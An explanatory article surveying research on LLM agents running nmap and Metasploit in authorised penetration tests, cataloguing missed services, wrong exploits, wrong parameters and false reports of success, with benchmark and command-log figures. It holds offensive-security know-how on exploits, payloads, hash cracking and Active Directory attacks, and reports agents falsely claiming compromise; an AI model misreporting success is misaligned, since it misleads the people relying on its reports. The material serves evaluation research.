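# How language-model agents misuse security tools: wrong exploits, wrong parameters and missed services

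## How a language model operates a scanner and an exploit framework

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, meant to find weaknesses before others do. Testers have long relied on a small set of standard tools, and since 2023 researchers have been giving the same tools to large language models. The model reads a tool's output and chooses the next action, which other software carries out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the software that builds the model's prompts, calls the tools, tracks the state of the work and schedules checks.

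Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, divide a test into five phases. The tester first finds the target and the programs it exposes, then confirms which part of it is open to attack, and then sets up whatever the attack needs, such as a login. The fourth phase is the attack itself, and the fifth is collecting evidence that it worked, such as the contents of a particular file. Two tools recur throughout the research on agents, the scanner nmap, used mainly in the first phase, and the exploit framework Metasploit, used mainly in the fourth.

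### Ports, services and exploits

A host is any computer on a network. It receives connections on numbered ports, and each of the two main protocols, TCP and UDP, has 65,536 of them. A program that listens on a port is called a service. Web servers usually listen on port 80 and mail servers on port 25, but either can use a different port.

Nmap sends probes to ports and classifies each port by the response. A port is open if a program accepts connections on it, and closed if it answers but no program is listening. It is filtered if a firewall or similar obstacle stops the probe, so that Nmap gets no usable answer. According to Nmap's *Port Scanning Basics*, a port's state depends partly on where the scan comes from, so the same port can appear open from a neighbouring machine and filtered from across the internet.

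Scanning more ports takes longer, so nmap by default scans only the 1,000 most common ones for each protocol. That finds roughly 93% of open TCP ports and 49% of open UDP ports, according to Nmap's *Port Selection Data and Strategies*; finding 99% of open TCP ports requires scanning 3,328. Nmap's author measured these frequencies in 2008, across tens of millions of internet addresses and some company networks. These old averages are of little use for a lab host whose designer has deliberately put the vulnerable service on an unusual port.

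A port number only hints at which program is behind it. Identifying the program and its version is called fingerprinting. Nmap's *Service and Version Detection* explains that Nmap sends further probes to each open port and compares the replies with about 6,500 known patterns. The version matters because a known vulnerability, which has a public identifier called a CVE number, usually affects only some releases of a program. Vendors often copy a security fix back into an older release, so even a correctly read version number cannot prove that a service is vulnerable. Nmap's *Chapter 7. Service and Application Version Detection* adds that, more rarely, administrators fake the number to make an unpatched service look patched.

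An exploit is a procedure that uses a vulnerability to make a program do something its owner did not intend. Metasploit, a product of the security company Rapid7, provides a large collection of ready-made exploits through a common interface. The user searches the collection, picks an exploit, picks a payload (the code that runs on the target if the exploit works) and fills in the parameters, which are the values needed for this run. Rapid7's *Glossary* distinguishes two common payloads by the direction of the connection. A bind shell waits on the target for the attacking machine to connect, while a reverse shell connects from the target to a listener on the attacking machine and so needs the correct address to connect back to. If the exploit and payload work, the tester gets a session, an open channel for sending commands to the target.

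### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Agents for penetration testing work on the same principle. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the task and a description of each tool with its parameters. If the model's text reply requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call, which ends the run.

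The model has no contact with the network except through this text, so a service that no scan reached does not appear in the prompt. Information can also drop out of the prompt, because the text grows with every call and models accept only a limited length. Codex deals with this by replacing a long history with a shorter version. If the shorter version omits a port number, the model is in the same position as if no scan had found it. The basic loop also has no step that checks a closing message announcing success against the actual state of the target.

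*PentestMCP* (Ezetta and Feng, 2025) describes a library that connects agents to nmap, Metasploit and two other tools, and shows several runs step by step. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 received the address of a lab server and instructions to find security issues and retrieve the password file. Its first call scanned every port and found a remote-login service and a web server. The second ran a vulnerability scanner, which listed several CVEs, including the Apache Struts flaw that attackers used in the 2017 Equifax breach. The third searched Metasploit for a matching exploit. Three more calls fetched the exploit's description, the list of compatible payloads, and the options for the payload the model had picked. The seventh call launched the attack and opened a session. Four more calls retrieved the password file and checked which account the agent controlled, and the model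 then wrote its report.

The seventh call required the most precision. It had to name the exploit and the payload, and give the target's address and port as well as the address and port to which the payload should connect back. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) tested six models and agents on such tasks in *From Capabilities to Performance*. They point out that a minor syntax or parameter error can make an attack fail, because nmap and Metasploit require exact input.

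### One invented host and four errors

A hypothetical host in a training lab runs three services. A remote-login service listens on port 22 and a web server on port 80, and neither has a useful flaw. An old backup program, release 3.1, listens on port 47310 and has a published vulnerability. The tester gives an agent the host's address and asks for the contents of one file.

The agent starts with a default nmap scan, which lists ports 22 and 80. The output omits port 47,310, because nmap never tried it, and includes no warning that anything is missing. The model then turns to the web server and may spend the rest of the run working on it competently but without result. This is a *missed service*, meaning that the agent never sees the service that matters or identifies it wrongly.

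Suppose instead that the scan covers every port and finds the backup program. The program's reply to nmap's probes contains two numbers, 3.1 for the release and 4.0 for the protocol, and the model mistakes 4.0 for the release. Metasploit has one exploit for the 3.x releases and another for the 4.x releases, so the model picks the second, which cannot work here. *Wrong exploit selection* means choosing an exploit that does not fit the right service, as here, or attacking the wrong service altogether. An agent that fingerprints the backup program as some other program has made the previous error, a missed service, while one that recognises the program but misreads its version has selected the wrong exploit.

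In a third version of the run, the model reads the release correctly and picks the exploit that fits. The attacking machine has two network addresses, one on the lab network and one on an office network that the target cannot reach, and the model enters the office address as the return address. The exploit works and the payload starts on the target, but the payload cannot connect to the office address and exits, so Metasploit reports no session. This is an example of *wrong parameters*, where the agent runs a suitable tool or exploit with missing, invalid or mistaken values.

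Ezetta and Feng saw both of the later errors in a small comparison of four models on two targets. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly identified the Struts flaw but chose a payload for ARM processors, while the server had an x64 processor, the type common in PCs and servers. On the second target, a Windows machine, the same model misidentified the vulnerability and delivered an exploit that did not fit. Two targets are too few to estimate an error rate, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the cases show that the example of the invented host is realistic.

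The fourth error, a *false success*, comes at the end of a run, when the model reports that an attack worked but the evidence does not show it. For example, the wrong exploit might make the backup program return a strange error page, which the model takes as a sign that its code ran, so it reports the host as compromised. A false success can follow any of the other three errors, and it hides them because a reader of the report has no reason to look for a cause of failure. The agents in Yu and colleagues' study reported success in 132 of 360 runs, but only 69 runs met the researchers' criteria. Those criteria are somewhat stricter than the definition here because they also exclude correct results that an agent guessed or reached through an unrelated weakness.

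### Why different errors look the same to the agent

On the invented host, an unsuitable exploit and a wrong return address both ended with the same message that no session had been created. This ambiguity long predates language models. In 2010, a new user told the Metasploit mailing list that they kept getting this message when attacking a test machine, even though a Microsoft tool had confirmed the vulnerability. Metasploit's creator, Moore (2010), listed several possible causes in his reply, *Re: Great tool, but facing error initially*. A firewall on the attacker's side may block the returning connection, security software on the target may block the payload, or the user may have set the wrong target type. The target may also have an unusual configuration or not be vulnerable. Rapid7's *Can't Exploit Machines?* (2012) adds that the vulnerability scanner may have raised a false alarm.

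Moore advised checking the firewall, reversing the direction of the connection, and trying another payload. Each step tests a different explanation, so the tester has to keep several in mind. An agent that settles on one too early will fix the wrong thing. After seeing "no session", it may discard the right exploit and look for another, even though only the return address was wrong.

A timeout is also hard to interpret, because the service may have crashed, a filter may be dropping the traffic, or the agent may have the wrong port. Nmap cannot determine whether a port is open when a filter silently drops its probes. In one run that Yu and colleagues describe, EnIGMA, an agent built for hacking competitions, encountered repeated timeouts while working on a known vulnerability. It began checking connectivity and guessing at protocols, and never returned to the exploit.

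Some errors trigger an error message. When OpenAI's GPT-5 left out a required parameter in one of Ezetta and Feng's runs, the tool rejected the call and named the missing parameter, which the model supplied on a later call. Wrong values in a valid format are the problem, because the software accepts them.

The delay between an error and its visible symptom adds to the confusion. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of general-purpose agents, none of them penetration tests, to find where the fatal error entered. The median was 18% of the way into the run, and the visible symptom followed after a further 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, some earlier output had already contradicted the error, but the agents mostly did not act on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The pattern still fits the lab host, where the decisive mistake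 is a scan in the first minute and the symptom is a series of failed attacks on a harmless web server.

### How small error rates compound

If a run needs *N* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the run, then the run succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. For ten steps at 95%, this is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60, so the agent would fail in about four runs out of ten.

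| Each step right | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to *s*. This is roughly ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is the accuracy per step. The chance falls to 50% after about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%, so a gain of four percentage points per step allows a run about five times as long.

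The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real runs break all three assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of keeping a running total of numbers from a list, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the more new ones the models made. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models. For Qwen3 30B, the formula predicted 33% success on long tasks, but the measured rate was 22%. Average success across all ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to about 51% on long ones, whereas the formula would give about 34%. Errors evidently compound faster than the formula predicts for some models and slower for others.

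Repair makes the largest difference. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking up a hidden error at each step, and a run with a hidden error has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of noticing and removing the error, about six in ten survive. The numbers are illustrative, but the effect of repair is why it matters so much that "no session" has half a dozen possible causes. An agent cannot remove an error it has attributed to something else. The 60% figure for ten steps is likewise a baseline, not a forecast for any actual agent.

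### What each kind of study can observe

Researchers study these errors in several ways. The simplest is to test one decision at a time, by giving the model a finished scan result and asking it to name the exploit or fill in the parameters. Because the right answer is known, errors can be counted accurately, but the test cannot show whether the agent would have obtained that scan result by itself or noticed its mistake a step later. Researchers can also examine command logs, which record every call with its values and the tool's response. Input that the tool rejected is easy to find in these logs, but input that was plausible and wrong is hard to find.

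An audit of complete run logs can trace a failure to its root cause, but it requires human judgement. Two of Yu and colleagues' annotators independently labelled the same 60 failed runs, and their agreement on causes averaged 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lab networks with many hosts are well suited to studying missed services and wrong targets, because whoever built the network has a full list of what the agent should have found. To measure how much a given error reduces success, researchers have to intervene, for example by giving the agent the correct service and counting how many more runs succeed. Live networks and practitioners' reports include real defences and real disorder, but nobody has a list of the services the agent missed.

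## Tests of single decisions: matching services to exploits and filling in parameters

In an early test of single decisions, *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* (2023), Moskal, Laney and colleagues at MIT checked how well GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, could match a service to an exploit. (A script kiddie is an attacker who runs other people's tools without understanding them.) They used Metasploitable 2, a practice machine that Rapid7 made deliberately vulnerable. They exposed one of ten services at a time and asked the model for Metasploit commands, repeating the test ten times per service.

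They sorted the answers into four classes: those that gained access, those that ran without gaining access, those that were correct except for a syntax error, and those that were the wrong action.

| Exposed service | Gained access | Ran, no access | Syntax error | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vsftpd 2.3.4 (file transfer) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL 8.3.7 (database) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
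| UnrealIRC (chat) | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Samba 4.X (file sharing) | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Port 513 (remote login) | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MySQL 5.0.51 (database) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenSSH 4.7 (remote login) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Telnet (remote login) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Apache 2.2.8 (web server) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| SMTP (mail) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All services | 51 | 3 | 12 | 34 |

The model gained access in 51 of 100 runs, but results varied widely between services. It got into five services at least eight times out of ten and never got into four others. Moskal and colleagues had set the model to produce varied output, yet it proposed the same action all ten times for Telnet, Apache and SMTP, so rerunning it does not help with this kind of error.

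### Weak passwords and invented paths

The way into OpenSSH and Telnet on this machine was a weak password. An exploit module needs a flaw in the program, so no module could have worked, and the model should have tried likely passwords instead. But a scan result doesn't show that a password is weak, and the model was prompted for commands to exploit a vulnerable service. Moskal and colleagues concede that their agent tended to launch exploits and rarely looked for insecure settings by using a service normally. The model failed on Apache for a similar reason, because the weakness was in the web pages, not the server program.

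SMTP was not vulnerable in this configuration, so the model should have left it alone, but it attacked SMTP every time. On port 513 the model proposed exploits for vsftpd, Samba and PostgreSQL, apparently as guesses. The table records eight of those attempts as gaining access, which is hard to explain if port 513 was the only one open, so that row may be wrong.

The syntax errors were mistakes in module paths. Metasploit files each module under a path based on its type, platform and service, and the user has to give that path exactly. A model that writes the path from memory can easily produce one that looks right but does not exist. In the OpenSSH runs, the model put a module in the wrong directory, but the module was also useless against a weak password. With the correct path, those eight syntax errors would have been wrong actions, bringing the number of wrong actions to 42 of the 49 failures.

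Models newer than GPT-3.5 still invent module paths. In *APT-Agent* (2026), a model that had to list the user accounts on an SSH server named a nonexistent module among the Linux exploits, but the real module is a scanner in another branch of the collection. The system now checks every path against a list of 3,253 valid modules before it runs anything. This check easily catches invented paths, but it does not catch real modules that do not fit the target.

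### Choosing what to attack

Moskal and colleagues' four classes show that a choice was wrong, but not which piece of reasoning failed. To locate the failure, *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides a penetration test into six stages: collecting information about the target, gathering possible weaknesses, filtering out those that do not apply, deciding which to attack next, writing an exploit, and revising it if it fails. Ordinary scanning tools collected the information by fixed rules, without a language model, so the benchmark does not measure whether a model would scan the right ports.

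The benchmark has 346 tasks in 12 web-facing scenarios, which the team rebuilt from real incidents. Three professional testers worked through every scenario independently, and a panel of five experts checked and merged their answers. In the stage tests, each model received the experts' answer to the preceding stage, so a mistake in one stage could not affect the next. The nine models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, and the newest dates from August 2025.

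| Stage | What the score measures | Mean of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering weaknesses | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
| Filtering weaknesses | Overlap with the experts' selection | 0.55 |
| Deciding what to attack next | Agreement with the experts' priorities | 0.25 |
| Writing an exploit | Share that runs without a syntax error | 0.69 |
| Writing an exploit | Share that has the intended effect | 0.26 |
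| Revising an exploit | Share of syntax errors repaired | 0.60 |

Overlap is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. If a model and the experts each list ten weaknesses and share five, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. In the gathering stage, the models found on average 45% of the weaknesses the experts listed, and 39% of what the models listed was correct. They did worst on weaknesses without a CVE number, which people describe in blog posts and forums instead of a standard database.

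Sometimes the models searched for flaws in the wrong layer of the software. In one scenario, the target ran JimuReport, a reporting program built on the Spring Boot framework. JimuReport has published vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code on the server, but most models searched only for flaws in Spring Boot. This error resembles a missed service, except that the scan had found the port.

About half of the filtering errors came from version numbers. When told that a flaw affected ThinkPHP versions "5.0.0 ≤ ThinkPHP5 ≤ 5.0.23", models wrongly concluded that version 5.0.20 was outside the range, a mistake that makes an agent discard a suitable exploit before trying it. They answered correctly when the prompt described the range in plain English.

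Deciding what to attack next was the hardest of the choices. Models and experts gave every weakness a priority from 0 to 4, and Yang and colleagues computed

*P* = *ρ* × *J*

where *ρ* is the rank correlation between the two sets of priorities (1 if the order is the same, about 0 if the orders are unrelated) and *J* is the overlap between the two top-priority groups. They multiply the two because a model can order the unimportant weaknesses perfectly and still get the top wrong. In one scenario Qwen-Plus reached a correlation of 0.976, but it put only one weakness in the top group where the experts had three. Its score was 0.976 × 1/3, or 0.325.

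The best model, Qwen-Max, averaged 0.34. Ranking weaknesses by their published severity scores gave 0.245, about as good as the average model. Yang and colleagues found that models judged each weakness by itself, without accounting for the steps that had to come first. In one scenario, an attacker must log in as administrator before uploading a malicious file, and GPT-4o missed that the upload depended on the login. When the researchers gave the models the immediate goal of each step, the mean score rose to 0.50.

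The score is strict, though, so a mean of 0.25 does not mean that three in four choices were wrong. In the Qwen-Plus example, the one weakness the model ranked highest was also among the experts' top choices, so an agent following the model would have attacked a good target.

In *Pen-Strategist*, Ginige, Marasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn a strategy into one of nine standard next steps and choose the tools for it from a set of eleven. They took the correct answers from published solutions to practice machines. Each solution records one route that worked, but another may work as well. Claude 4.5 Sonnet matched the published step in 63% of cases and the exact set of tools in 25%. A small classifier trained on the same kind of solutions reached 83% for steps and 49% for tools, though part of that lead may come from learning how the solutions were labelled.

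### The right CVE and the wrong exploit

An agent that has identified the right vulnerability still needs an exploit for it, and Metasploit often has none. Yang and colleagues also ran an automatic search of Metasploit for a module to match each weakness, and it produced a working attack in only 5.6% of the tasks. An agent can instead use exploits that people publish on sites such as GitHub, where one vulnerability can have more than ten exploits.

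In *AEAS*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 611 of these public exploits by hand, covering 64 vulnerabilities, on virtual machines they had set up to be vulnerable. Only 51.4% worked as intended. Another 18.8% confirmed that the vulnerability was present but could not exploit it, and 29.8% failed. For 17 of the 64 vulnerabilities, no exploit worked.

An agent should therefore conclude little from one failed attempt with a public exploit, because the exploit may well be broken and the target vulnerable. If the agent rules out the vulnerability after that one failure, it makes a selection error that knowledge of CVEs would not have prevented.

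AEAS ranks such exploits without running them. A language model reads each exploit's code and documentation and answers fixed questions, such as whether the attack needs a password or an unusual configuration. A formula then combines the answers into a score, with weights based on the judgement of experienced testers. Shen and colleagues tested it on the 47 vulnerabilities that had at least one working exploit. The top-ranked exploit worked for 80.9% of them, and one of the top three worked every time.

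They compare the 80.9% with 51.4% for a random pick. A fair baseline would probably be higher, because the 51.4% includes exploits for the 17 vulnerabilities where nothing worked, which the ranking test left out. Still, the result is encouraging given how rough the underlying judgements were. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the ranking, correctly answered only 64% of a sample of questions about attack complexity, and DeepSeek-R1, the best of seven models, answered 83%. The ranking can evidently work despite many wrong answers, as long as good exploits score higher on the whole.

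Some faults are not visible in an exploit's text. AEAS gave high scores to a thoroughly documented exploit that failed when the researchers ran it and to another that was a decoy.

### Code that runs and code that works

In the exploit-writing stage of PentestEval, models received the chosen weakness, a sample attack, the target's address and the intended effect. They had to produce a Python script or a command for an existing tool. On average, 69% of the exploits ran without a syntax error, but only 26% had the intended effect.

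The gap between running and working was widest for Python scripts, of which 74% ran and 20% worked. Of the commands, 55% ran and 44% worked. The breakdown by model must contain an error, because it lists more working commands than running commands for both Qwen models. If the reported share of their commands that ran is too low, the real gap is wider. Claude 3.7's answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, roughly a page and a half of text, which may have cut off some of its scripts.

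Yang and colleagues examined the failed exploits and found four causes. Missing parameters affected nearly half of the failures. For example, an exploit for CVE-2023-25826 needs twelve parameters, but GPT-4o's version had only four, and the attack never triggered. The models were given a sample attack, so this looks more like a failure to copy all the parameters than a gap in knowledge.

In about a third of the failures, the model had altered or dropped special characters. Many attacks depend on strange-looking text, such as encoded strings or unusual separators, to get past a filter. The researchers suspect that models treat these characters as errors and correct them. Other exploits relied on helper scripts, files or server addresses that do not exist. The fourth cause, and the main reason that commands failed, was misuse of tools, such as using options that a tool does not have or does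 not accept together.

Apart from the invented files and addresses, these are all forms of wrong parameters. The experts had already chosen the weakness, so the models had little chance to pick the wrong exploit. The distribution of causes therefore doesn't show how often the two errors occur relative to each other in a complete run.

Newer models still have trouble with parameters. Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026), in *KaliBench*, gave models 5,000 requests in plain English and asked for the exact command. The requests cover 1,642 tools from Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with a large collection of security software. The team ran the test under three conditions, with these average results for 24 configurations of open-weight models:

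| What the model received | Right tool | Entire command right |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | 72.0% | 22.3% |
| The request and 20 possible tools | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| The request, 20 possible tools and their documentation | 94.6% | 73.1% |

The list of tools almost eliminated wrong choices of tool but only slightly increased the number of correct commands. The documentation helped much more, which suggests that the models mostly did not know the options. They mixed up the short and long forms of an option, made up long forms for tools that have only short ones, or wrote a singular where the tool requires a plural. Even with the documentation, about a quarter of the commands contained an error.

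Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary systems, giving them only the request. GPT-5.6 Sol got 62% of the commands entirely right, and OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5, got 52%. Claude Opus 5 got only 44%, mainly because more than a quarter of its answers were missing, probably due to safety restrictions. Of the commands it did write, 60% were entirely right.

These figures probably understate how well the models would do in a penetration test. The scoring accepts alternative names for an option but not a different command that does the same job. The test also includes about three requests per tool, so an obscure program counts as much as nmap. Command logs are needed to measure how often agents get parameters wrong with the tools they actually use.

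### Inherited errors and second attempts

In a complete run, nobody corrects the model's list of weaknesses before it chooses one. Yang and colleagues measured the effect by linking the stages into a pipeline in which GPT-4o handled every stage and each output went directly to the next. They ran the pipeline three times on each of the 12 scenarios, starting from the same ready-made scan data. It reached the end of the experts' attack chain in 11 of 36 runs (31%). This result is for a simple pipeline with a 2024 model, so it doesn't show how often current agents succeed.

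The researchers then replaced parts of the pipeline's work with the experts' answers. With the experts' list of weaknesses, success rose to 50%. Adding expert filtering raised it to 53%, or one more successful run. When the pipeline also received the experts' decisions about what to attack next, it succeeded in 67% of the runs. Errors in choosing what to attack therefore caused about as many failures as errors in writing and revising exploits, which account for the third of runs that still failed. A test of exploit writing alone would have missed about half of the failures because it starts with the right weakness.

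Isolated tests can also make a model look worse than it is, because they usually allow only one attempt. In the stage test, GPT-4o's exploits had the intended effect 27% of the time. Every scenario needs at least two successful steps, and at that rate two steps would both succeed in about 7% of runs. The pipeline with the experts' choices succeeded in 67%, but it could work through several weaknesses and revise each exploit up to five times. The comparison is rough because the steps differ in difficulty.

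People also need second attempts to get exploits working. When Shen and colleagues tested public exploits by hand, even those that worked needed an average of 1.1 corrections, for things such as syntax, configuration or missing software.

PentestEval's revision stage only partly tests this ability. It consists of 36 exploits with syntax errors, and a repair counts as a success once the code runs, whether or not the attack works. Given the error message, the models repaired about 60% of the exploits within five attempts. The stage contains no exploits that run but fail because of a wrong value, such as a wrong return address.

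## Command logs: how often the parameters are wrong

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) uses command logs to count an agent's errors during attacks on a simulated company network. On average, 35.9% of the commands in a run were invalid, but the agent took over at least one user account in each of the six runs.

The target was Game of Active Directory, a practice network of five Windows servers. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers, grouped into domains. This network has three domains, and scripts imitate employees at work. The agent started with a Kali Linux machine inside the network, as if an attacker had already got past the outer defences, and tried to take over as many accounts as it could.

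OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is the planner, which keeps a list of tasks, chooses the next one and writes a briefing for it. GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, is the executor, which turns the briefing into commands, reads the results and retries if necessary, for up to ten rounds per task. It then reports back, and the harness clears the executor's memory before the next task. Each of the six runs lasted two hours, and together they produced about 1,270 commands and used 72 different tools.

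### Errors that a tool rejects and errors that it accepts

Happe, a professional penetration tester, sorted the invalid commands into two types. A *Type 1* error breaks the tool's input rules, for example by omitting a mandatory parameter, and the tool usually returns an error message immediately. A *Type 2* error is a nonsensical value that the tool accepts, such as a random network address, and the command fails later. Both types are wrong parameters, and Yu and colleagues include similar errors under "tool misuse". The 35.9% also includes calls to programs that were missing from the machine.

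Error rates differed widely between tools:

| Tool | Purpose | Calls | Type 1 | Type 2 | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nmap | Scanning ports | 46 | 10.9% | 6.5% | 17.4% |
| smbclient | Reading shared folders | 231 | 6.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| nxc | Trying logins, listing accounts | 244 | 39.8% | 7.0% | 46.7% |
| GetUserSPNs | Requesting data for guessing service passwords | 44 | 13.6% | 52.3% | 65.9% |
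| hashcat | Cracking password hashes | 34 | 0% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

GPT-4o handled nmap comparatively well but had far more trouble with nxc, which Happe and Cito cite as an example of convoluted syntax. An nxc command has separate places for program, network protocol and add-on module options. Most of the errors were of a kind that the tool rejects.

Hashcat failed for a different reason. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and hashcat guesses passwords until one produces the same hash. It needs the hash in exactly the right format, and in 32 of 34 calls the format was wrong. Sometimes the model had entered only a placeholder instead of a hash. Knowing hashcat's options does not prevent this error. The distinction between the two error types is also unclear here, because hashcat prints a warning when it cannot read a hash. Happe and Cito still count the error as Type 2, presumably because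 hashcat accepts the command itself.

The share of invalid commands ranged from 27.5% to 45.7% across six runs. Oddly, the three runs with the highest shares took over two or three accounts each, while the other three took over one each. Six runs are too few to show that agents with more invalid commands tend to take over more accounts, but the share of invalid commands seems to be a poor guide to how far an agent gets.

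### How a wrong value becomes a missed service

Type 2 errors often produce misleading network errors. Nmap and nxc, for example, accept several hostnames separated by spaces. If the model separates them with commas, the tool parses the whole list as one nonexistent hostname, and the agent gets a network error even though every host is running normally.

If the tester adds a second machine to the invented lab and the agent separates the two names with a comma, even a scan of every port finds nothing. The agent may conclude that both machines are offline. The wrong parameter has caused it to miss a service, the backup program on port 47310.

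Usernames cause similar trouble. Tools that list accounts often print them as user@domain, which nxc does not accept, so an agent that copies a name exactly from one tool's output into an nxc command makes an error. Putting the domain first, with a single backslash before the username, also fails, because a Linux shell removes a lone backslash after the model has written the command and before nxc receives it. *QuoteBench* (2026) examines this problem in programming agents, whose commands can pass through several layers of software that each reinterpret quotation marks and special characters. Such errors significantly reduced the agents' success, and telling the models about the layers helped.

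In one of Happe and Cito's runs, the planner appears to have misread a Type 2 error. The agent had found a directory in a shared folder, but its attempts to open the directory failed with a "bad network name" error. The planner then wrote in its notes that the agent had found no useful credentials or files there. One of the Type 2 errors that Happe and Cito describe is adding a directory to a path where smbclient expects only the server and the shared folder. That mistake would explain the message, and if so, the agent ruled out the directory without looking inside.

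Happe and Cito had anticipated some of these problems. Their prompt explained which separator to use and warned that many tools report invalid login data as a connection error. The model had this guidance when it produced the 35.9% error rate.

### Repairing a command

GPT-4o corrected many of its errors because the tool's reply contained the answer. With ldapsearch, a tool for querying a company directory, it commonly wrote a lower-case *h* before the server's name, but the tool expects a capital. The lower-case letter happens to bring up the help page, which lists the right option. When a program was missing, the executor installed it. Vague messages were less useful. For example, a "connection error" that really meant an invalid password gave it no reason to change the password.

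When the executor got stuck, the planner, o1, could suggest a fix. In one run, neither of two password crackers could read a captured hash. The planner instructed the executor to capture it again in a compatible format, and the new hash yielded the password and a working account. This kind of repair is slower, and it is also more expensive, since o1 accounted for 94% of the cost of the runs.

A calculation with invented repair rates shows how much this matters. Suppose that an attack needs ten valid commands, and that the first version of each is invalid with probability *e* = 0.359. The agent then has up to *k* attempts to repair the command, and each attempt works with probability *r*. It ends up with a valid command with probability

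*q* = 1 − *e*(1 − *r*)<sup>*k*</sup>

and with ten valid commands with probability *q*<sup>10</sup>. If *r* is 0.6 for clear error messages and 0.1 for vague ones, the chance of getting all ten is as follows:

| Attempts at repair | Clear messages | Vague messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 21% | 2% |
| 2 | 55% | 3% |
| 3 | 79% | 5% |

With clear messages, an agent that gets more than a third of its commands wrong can still complete a ten-step attack most of the time. A real agent can also drop one line of attack and try another, which the formula does not account for. At the end of a run, Happe and Cito's planner still had an average of 6.5 promising leads it had not followed up. Even so, in every run it got stuck at least once on a single task, which it typically ordered more than five times in a row.

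Other agents corrected their commands less often. Huang and colleagues found that malformed commands persisted even when the models had corrective feedback. The exception was PenHeal, which retrieves relevant instructions before it writes a command and had more reliable syntax. In *PenTest2.0* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model related to Happe and Cito's executor, kept suggesting commands that had already failed.

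### What the planner and executor fail to pass on

The executor loses what it has learned about a tool when the harness clears its memory. It may discover how to name the server in ldapsearch during one task, then make the same mistake at the start of the next. With about 45 tasks per run, one misconception can appear in the log many times, so the number of distinct mistakes must be smaller than the number of invalid commands.

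Information also gets lost between the planner and the executor. The planner sometimes ordered the executor to crack a particular user's hash but left the hash out of the briefing, even though it had been prompted to include such details. The executor then searched its machine for a saved copy or tried to capture the hash from the network again. If neither worked, the task failed. These omissions may also explain some of the placeholders that hashcat received.

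Happe and Cito considered giving the executor its own store of facts. That would keep the hash available, but it would complicate commands that run in parallel. The harness would also no longer be able to resume an interrupted run from the planner's list alone.

Agents also waste time on programs that wait for input. If an agent opens a shared folder with smbclient but leaves out the password, the program prompts for it. The harness cannot type a reply, so the command hangs until the harness stops it after ten minutes, a twelfth of the run. A database tool also hung when GPT-4o started it without a query.

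Some timeouts are expected, however. Programs that record network traffic run until stopped, and the harness uses the time limit to end them and collect their output. After ten minutes without a result, the agent has to work out whether the program was waiting for a password or the network was quiet.

### A missing field in a Metasploit call

PentestMCP includes too few run logs to calculate an error rate, but one log shows call by call how a Type 1 error was repaired. In that run, Ezetta and Feng's GPT-5 agent left out a required parameter. The target was a Windows 7 practice machine with the EternalBlue flaw, which the WannaCry malware exploited in 2017. The agent found the matching exploit in Metasploit and looked up its description, the available payloads and the options for the payload it had chosen.

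In the next call, GPT-5 tried to launch the attack, specifying the exploit and the payload but omitting the mandatory field for the exploit's options, such as the target's address. After the error message, it reread the exploit's description and repeated the call with the field included, and a session opened. The printed log omits the field's contents, so readers cannot check which values the model used.

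Missing knowledge had little to do with this error, since the tool's description in the prompt listed its parameters and the model had just looked up what the exploit and payload needed. Documentation helped greatly in KaliBench, but a model can still leave something out when it has the documentation.

The repair was easy because PentestMCP presents each Metasploit function to the model as a separate tool with declared fields, so the software can detect a missing field. It does not detect a wrong value. When GPT-4o, using the same toolkit, chose a payload for the wrong type of processor, the call passed this check and the attack failed. Malformed commands, which *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) counts among its "Type A" failures, are the obvious target for experiments with better tool interfaces.

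### Counts for newer models

Happe and Cito's 35.9% comes from one practice network and two models released in 2024. They counted only obvious Type 2 errors, so the figure leaves out many plausible but wrong values. For example, a well-formed request would pass as valid even if it went to the wrong one of two real servers. Professional testers who reviewed the logs found such cases. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks? — RCR Report* (Happe and Cito, 2026) lists attacks that would have worked with a minimal change, including one where the agent paired a real server with the wrong domain. But some of the errors they counted were harmless, such as listing a directory that does not exist.

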